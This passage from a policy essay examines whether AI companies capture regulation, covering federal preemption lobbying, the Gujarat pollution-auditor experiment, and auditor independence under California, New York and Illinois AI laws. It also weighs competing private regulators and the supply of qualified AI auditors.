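The developer would prefer the first outcome, but it may be unattainable. The Senate rejected a broad form of preemption by 99 votes to 1 in 2025. If a bill with no national rule has a 5 per cent chance of passing, lobbying for it leaves the developer with an expected cost of $95 million. If a bill with the weaker national rule has a 50 per cent chance, the expected cost is $65 million. By lobbying for the weaker rule, the developer can truthfully say that it wants mandatory regulation, even though it would face fewer safety duties than before.

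Part of its gain, the $40 million no longer spent on dealing with different state laws, harms nobody. Small firms covered by such laws are least able to afford this cost, so a national rule may help new competitors even if it weakens safety. This is the opposite of what Stigler's theory predicts. The fall in the cost of safety duties from $60 million to $30 million might harm the public, unless the cheaper rule works just as well.

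Timing also gives companies a reason to accept a compromise. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom says in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that preemption gets harder as states pass more laws. A three-year freeze would stop states from responding to new dangers, and AI can change a great deal in that time.

A company that objects only to the patchwork of state laws should welcome the third outcome in the table, a national rule as strict as the strictest state's, while one that objects to strictness will look for reasons to oppose it. A company's response to that outcome would therefore show which it objects to. Lehane supports state laws until Congress acts and says that making them consistent "does not mean freezing requirements in place", but he does not say whether states could still go further once a national law exists.

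Congress may soon force companies to take more specific positions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting a later bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the national rule. Support for this version would be strong evidence that a company wants more than relief from state law. Opposition would not be conclusive, because a company would still have to deal with the stricter states separately.

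### Which form of capture fits better

There is much stronger evidence that AI companies try to weaken rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, than that they use rules to keep out competitors. Companies worked to narrow the EU AI Act and SB 1047, and Leading the Future's donors paid for a campaign against state regulation. The evidence that companies seek entry barriers is mostly plausible motives and Altman's 2023 request for licensing. That evidence would be much stronger if a leading developer had lobbied to lower a threshold so that it covered small rivals, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both defended exemptions for small developers.

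This is a judgement about what companies have tried to do. No one has proven that they succeeded against the public interest through either form of capture, and the Senate's 99–1 vote shows that they can lose badly. OpenAI's position has also changed too recently to judge by its results.

Safety campaigners risk welcoming a modest national law while paying too little attention to a clause in it that overrides stronger state laws. This risk is more immediate than the one critics often raise, that campaigners lend credibility to companies seeking licensing rules that would exclude competitors.

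## Do the AI laws and audits adopted since 2025 guard against capture?

Some of the newest AI laws and company promises rely on third-party auditors to check whether a developer meets a law, a standard or its own commitments. The developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, so it can replace a strict one and get an easy report without lobbying anyone. Many financial auditors and credit-rating agencies are chosen and paid the same way. Some of the best evidence on how to fix this problem comes from factories in western India.

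### When factories stopped choosing their auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit. Each factory in the study normally hired a certified private firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent the readings to the regulator. The safeguards looked strict. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for a false report. A factory that filed no report risked losing its water and electricity.

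Yet the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing the work properly cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently selling reports without taking all the readings.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers put a random half of them under new rules:

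1. Each factory got an auditor chosen at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched these back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

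Under the old rules, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit, and many of these readings were just below it. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, to about 6 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so better auditors do not explain the change.

About six months after the last audit visits, the factories' average emissions were also lower under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

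Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay alone would not stop a factory from paying extra for a good report, and back-checks alone would leave auditors with a reason to build a reputation for leniency. A simple condition shows how this works. An auditor who cares only about money will report honestly if

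*q* × *L* > *R* + *S*

Here *q* is the chance of getting caught in a false report, *L* is what the auditor loses if caught, *R* is the future business that a lenient report protects, and *S* is the money saved by skipping the work. Suppose a false report on an AI developer would protect $1 million of future business and save $500,000, with a 20 per cent chance of getting caught. The loss must then exceed $7.5 million to keep the auditor honest. If a public body assigns the auditors, the developer has no future business to offer, and the loss need only exceed $2.5 million.

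Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other industries, and parts of the reform would be hard to copy for AI. A second team could measure the same chimney with the same method ten days later, but nobody has an equally settled way to measure whether a model would deceive its developer. A back-check could therefore confirm that an auditor ran its tests and reported them correctly, but not that they were the right tests. Wide coverage would be easier, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and a regulator could back-check every audit instead of a fifth of the readings.

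### What the new rules require

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, requires no outside auditor. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025). The law also protects employees who report violations. The Attorney General enforces it and can seek penalties of up to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

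Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Her office said at the signing that the law would require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the developers, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Because public officials do the checking, developers can't choose their examiner, but the officials still depend heavily on what developers tell them.

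Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires large developers with revenue over $500 million to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Making audits compulsory does not remove the conflict of interest, since Gujarat's factory audits were compulsory too. If developers can pick and replace their auditors, the auditors will not have much reason to be tough.

California adopted two more AI laws in September 2026, both about auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, only those on it may sell or conduct audits of whether an AI company's internal controls meet state law. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher grade, the "independent verification organisation", for auditors who demonstrate expertise in assessing risk. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that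 industry could not be left to "grade its own homework". But neither law requires a developer to have an audit, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states this explicitly.

Another law can require audits. SB 1119, signed the next day, requires companies that run companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). For frontier models, California now has rules for auditors but does not require anyone to hire one.

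| Rule | Who is covered | Outside check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | State office | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers with revenue over $500 million | Independent audit every year | Audits start in 2028 |
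| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | Developers may hire an auditor but need not | Signed September 2026; registration compulsory from 2029 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | External auditor | Voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Outside evaluators working inside the company | Promised by the companies |

None of these rules requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, so none of them is licensing for AI. AB 1405 comes closest, but it requires auditors to register, not developers. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), auditors register by supplying information such as their certifications, services and procedures. If the state starts rejecting applicants instead of simply recording these details, registration will become an occupational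 licence, and established auditors will have a reason to ask for tougher entry requirements.

BABL AI, an auditing firm, has backed AB 1405, and its chief executive testified for it. The firm may gain customers from the law, which gives it a motive but is not yet evidence of capture. A register also helps honest auditors, because customers can tell them from frauds. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the law's reporting and independence rules, which could favour large accounting firms over small technical ones. The exemption seems innocent, since accountants already answer to a professional board.

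### Who picks, pays and sets the standard

SB 813 lets a verification organisation take payment from the company it assesses, at "reasonable market rates", provided the fee does not depend on the result. This rules out paying for a favourable result, but a developer that dislikes the result can still hire a different organisation next year, without any contract mentioning it. The market rate can also be too low to pay for an honest audit, as it was in Gujarat.

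The law may even increase demand for lenient auditors. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, the company's having had an audit is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. This gives companies a financial reason to want a clean report, which could lead them to fix faults before the audit or to look for a lenient auditor.

AB 1405 limits conflicts of interest. Auditors may not examine their own earlier work, or take on a client if a financial or personal tie would reasonably be expected to affect their judgement. They also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the matter being audited at the client company within the previous 12 months. These rules are sensible, but so were Gujarat's, and until the experiment nobody there regularly repeated the auditors' work.

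The standard a company is audited against matters as much as who audits it. Under SB 53 each large developer writes its own framework, and AB 1405 requires every audit report to describe whether the company followed its internal safety standards. A developer could therefore pass by setting weak standards and following them. Such an audit still catches companies that violate their own standards, but it gives them no reason to adopt stricter ones.

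Verification organisations propose their own tests and methods when they apply, and the state's Government Operations Agency decides whether they qualify. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors may expose one another's weak practices, or they may agree on tests they all already pass. Publishing each company's suggestions alongside the final criteria would help outsiders tell which happened.

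The public will see fairly little of the audit results. AB 1405 requires auditors to give their report to the company they audit, and the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) mentions no duty to publish it. Verification organisations must report every year to the agency and the legislature, but these reports cover their methods, governance and funding. They can redact trade secrets if they explain why. In Gujarat, audit reports went straight to a regulator that could act on them, which is probably partly why factories cut their pollution.

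If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can investigate, remove it from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Neither law penalizes a company for a bad audit unless the audit reveals a breach of some other law.

### What the companies have offered

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both of the state's auditing laws. Supporting them cost OpenAI little, because they do not oblige it to hire anyone. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed even these laws, arguing that a separate Californian system would add to the patchwork of rules while national and international standards were still developing.

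Anthropic proposed a stronger framework in June 2026, according to *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that was written before the final amendments. Developers would regularly have to hire an independent evaluator and give it access to their best models and their latest risk report, unredacted. The evaluator would publish its own review and say where it disagreed with the developer, so the public would learn much more than it does under California's laws. But the developer would still do the hiring and might not rehire a critical evaluator.

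In an essay released at the same time, Dario Amodei called for mandatory third-party tests of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. He compared AI to aircraft and wanted the authorities to block or reverse the release of models that failed. His proposal would be licensing if developers had to wait for a pass before release. It is evidence, more recent than Altman's 2023 testimony, that a leading developer will ask for something close to a licence.

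The White House accord of September 2026 has much less force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and according to the Associated Press and Forbes it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that signed can choose its own auditor, agree the terms in private and drop the arrangement later. A company that does this mainly risks embarrassment, and only if outsiders find out.

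Earlier that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had also committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can ask follow-up questions and notice things that never reach a report, so problems should be harder to hide from them. But they may become attached to colleagues they see every day, and the company can revoke their access.

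The Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers a better model. It stations its own inspectors at American reactors, pays them itself and limits how long they stay at one plant. California may move in this direction. On 18 September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered the state agency to bring forward its work on the two auditing laws and to recommend by 16 November whether verification organisations should work on site at frontier developers. On-site work would be more useful if the state chose the people who did it and could send them back to a developer after they had criticised it in a report.

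### What changed before the bills became law

Early versions of the Californian bills differ a good deal from the final ones:

| Bill | Earlier version | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Annual independent audits | No audits |
| SB 53 | Maximum penalty of $10 million | Maximum of $1 million |
| SB 813 | Immunity from lawsuits for certified AI | An audit counts as evidence but is not conclusive |
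| SB 813 | Seven-member commission to set standards | An existing agency, with working groups |
| SB 813 | Review of standards at least once a year | "Regular" review |
| AB 1405 | No job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit | No seeking or accepting such a job during the audit |

Most of these changes weakened the rules. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005 per cent of a year's sales. The change to AB 1405 removed a well-known safeguard against the revolving door, so an auditor can now write a lenient report and apply for a job with the client immediately afterwards.

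By contrast, the change to SB 813's legal protection was an improvement. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the original plan, under which a private body approved by the Attorney General could certify a model and so protect its developer from lawsuits over harm. Companies would have had a strong incentive to choose the most lenient certifier, and injured people would have lost their claims if that certifier had been too lenient. The revised bill makes an audit one piece of evidence among others, which is much safer.

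The commission is harder to judge. Two of its members would have come from AI businesses, one large and one small. The others would have been an academic, a representative of civil society, a representative of workers, and the president of the accountancy board and the Attorney General, or their delegates. Companies could have tried to influence the commission, but civil society and workers would have had guaranteed seats. Under the final law, the agency only has to consult such groups "as appropriate".

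Companies had a clear motive to dilute SB 53, and several trade associations lobbied. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists two industry groups that opposed the bill and three more that wanted it amended, while Anthropic supported it. But there are other possible reasons for the dilution. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill the year before, which gave legislators a good reason to write something he would sign, and a new commission would have cost money. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this evidence is enough to suspect corrosive capture but not to prove it. Drafts, letters and meeting records might show whether particular companies asked for particular cuts, starting with the removal of the 12-month rule.

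The fear that safety rules would shut out small firms has less support in these laws. The revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the Illinois law exempt small developers from most of the duties, and SB 813 requires the agency to avoid duplicate paperwork where it can.

### Remedies that might work

Wei and colleagues, whose interviewees mostly feared weak rules, suggest several defences against industry influence. They call their suggestions preliminary, and some look much more useful than others.

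The first safeguard is public technical staff, because officials who understand AI models do not have to rely on a company's account of what the models can do. Wei and colleagues recommend fully funding the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that hosts the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. New York's new office could also provide this expertise if the state hires people who can run tests as well as read reports.

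Independent funding would deal with the conflict of interest most directly. A state could charge developers a levy in proportion to revenue and pay auditors from a central fund, as the Gujarat experiment did with research money. Developers would still bear the cost, but none could stop paying an auditor it disliked. AB 1405 sets registration fees for auditors, but these only cover the cost of administering the law.

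Limits on the revolving door must be short enough not to deter skilled recruits. A 12-month ban seems a fair compromise, perhaps with pay for those who can't find other work. An expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that government ethics offices often know too little about AI jobs to recognise a conflict of interest, so they may need training before any ban can be effective.

Disclosure takes little effort, but most of the experts doubted it would be enough. One thought that publishing lobbyists' meetings with officials would help only slightly. Another had been to dinners that stretched the limits on gifts as far as possible, and thought disclosure could make such events easier to challenge. A third said that American laws on lobbyists and foreign agents work because the authorities enforce them strictly. Disclosing audit findings would probably help more than disclosing dinners,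 because buyers, journalists and rival companies could act on the findings.

Access for civil society matters most before a law is drafted. An expert on European policy told Wei and colleagues that this early stage determines what the law looks like, and that powerful companies are often more involved in it than others. Consumer groups, unions and academics can point out harms that neither developers nor AI safety researchers look for. But they need money and time to take part, and long consultations can leave the rules years behind the technology.

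A fixed review date would help with that delay by forcing legislators to revisit an outdated threshold or test, even if a company wants to keep it. But if the law expires unless renewed, companies that dislike it only need to block the renewal. It would be safer to keep the old rules in force until the legislature replaces them, and to require the regulator to publish evidence on how they worked before each review. SB 813 asks for regular revision but sets no date.

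None of this does much about shared habits of thought. Many of the experts thought targeted measures could do little about that kind of influence. Auditors go to the same conferences as the people they audit, and one interviewee suspected that this was already affecting the auditors. Recruiting people from several professions and moving inspectors between companies should help a little.

### Should private overseers compete?

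Some reformers would let private bodies do more of the regulating. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, propose this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and would license private regulators able to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the required results.

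This plan has advantages in a field where a statute can be out of date within a year. Private regulators could pay market salaries and change their tests every month. A company that disliked a clumsy rule could move to a regulator with a better one instead of lobbying for an exemption.

The R Street Institute favors a smaller role for government. It argues that public regulation crowds out private arrangements, and that rules from several competing bodies can fit different kinds of model better than a single national code. In its view, a body that approved unsafe models would lose credibility and then customers, and having several bodies would leave industry with no single office to capture.

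The objection is that these overseers compete for the clients they judge. In Gujarat, dozens of firms competed to sell audits, which pushed prices below the cost of an honest audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so a factory that wanted a false report could find a firm to sell it one without having to capture the whole market. People living downwind had more interest in accurate reports, but they weren't the customers.

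The threat of losing credibility would keep an overseer careful only if its mistakes came to light soon enough. Users will quickly notice when a chatbot gives bad legal advice, but they may never notice that an overseer missed a small chance of catastrophe, because in most years no catastrophe happens, whether the overseer's tests are good or bad. Competition should therefore do more to improve everyday quality than to prevent rare disasters.

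Hadfield and Clark's version partly addresses this, since the government can withdraw a private regulator's licence. But Gujarat's regulator could also withdraw auditors' certificates, and false reports were still common. It had no routine way to find out which auditors were lying until the experiment introduced back-checks. A government that can't test models itself would have the same trouble with private AI regulators.

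Competition among auditors would do less harm if developers did not hire their own auditors. More auditors volunteered for the Gujarat scheme than it could use, even though the factories no longer chose them. A public agency could invite several auditing firms to compete for contracts, assign them to developers and give more work to those whose findings held up. That would keep the flexibility R Street wants while rewarding auditors for accuracy.

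### Who would do the checking?

The Gujarat reform relied on people who were already qualified. Each audit team had four members with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology. The engineering colleges that carried out the back-checks had long experience of measuring pollution, and the rules barred them from auditing the factories in the study, so they had no clients among them to please.

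AI has few institutions like those colleges. SB 813 requires verification organisations to have staff with "sufficient technical expertise", but a law cannot create those experts. As a rough illustration, suppose a thorough audit takes ten specialists three months, and a state wants one a year for each of ten developers. That would require 25 full-time people, plus another five if a fifth of the work were repeated. Those 30 people would be 5 per cent of the roughly 600 working in technical AI safety, according to the 2025 count. This seems feasible for one state, but less so if several governments want their own audits or the work requires experienced researchers, who are already scarce.

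Training programmes are the obvious source of more auditors, a benefit of field-building that placement figures don't measure. Someone who learns to design evaluations at ARENA could later use that skill to check a developer's claims for the public. Policy fellows may help too, because the legislature needs people who know enough to ask why a 12-month ban was dropped.

But training programmes such as MATS also tie future auditors to the companies, because a fellow may later have to audit her mentor's employer. AB 1405's 12-month rule would seldom apply to former trainees, because it covers people who were responsible for the matter under audit. Oversight bodies could reduce these ties by also recruiting from computer security, accident investigation and accounting, and teaching those recruits about AI. These recruits would take longer to train, but fewer of them would be checking a former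 mentor's work.

A trained auditor's usefulness depends on the rules she works under. Some audit firms in Gujarat employed the same kind of staff under both sets of rules but reported more truthfully under one of them. Training 50 more AI auditors might therefore achieve little if developers can hire the most agreeable ones. A central fund wouldn't help much either if the agency had nobody competent to assign. A funder that wants better oversight should pay for both training and people to work out how a state would assign auditors and check their reports.
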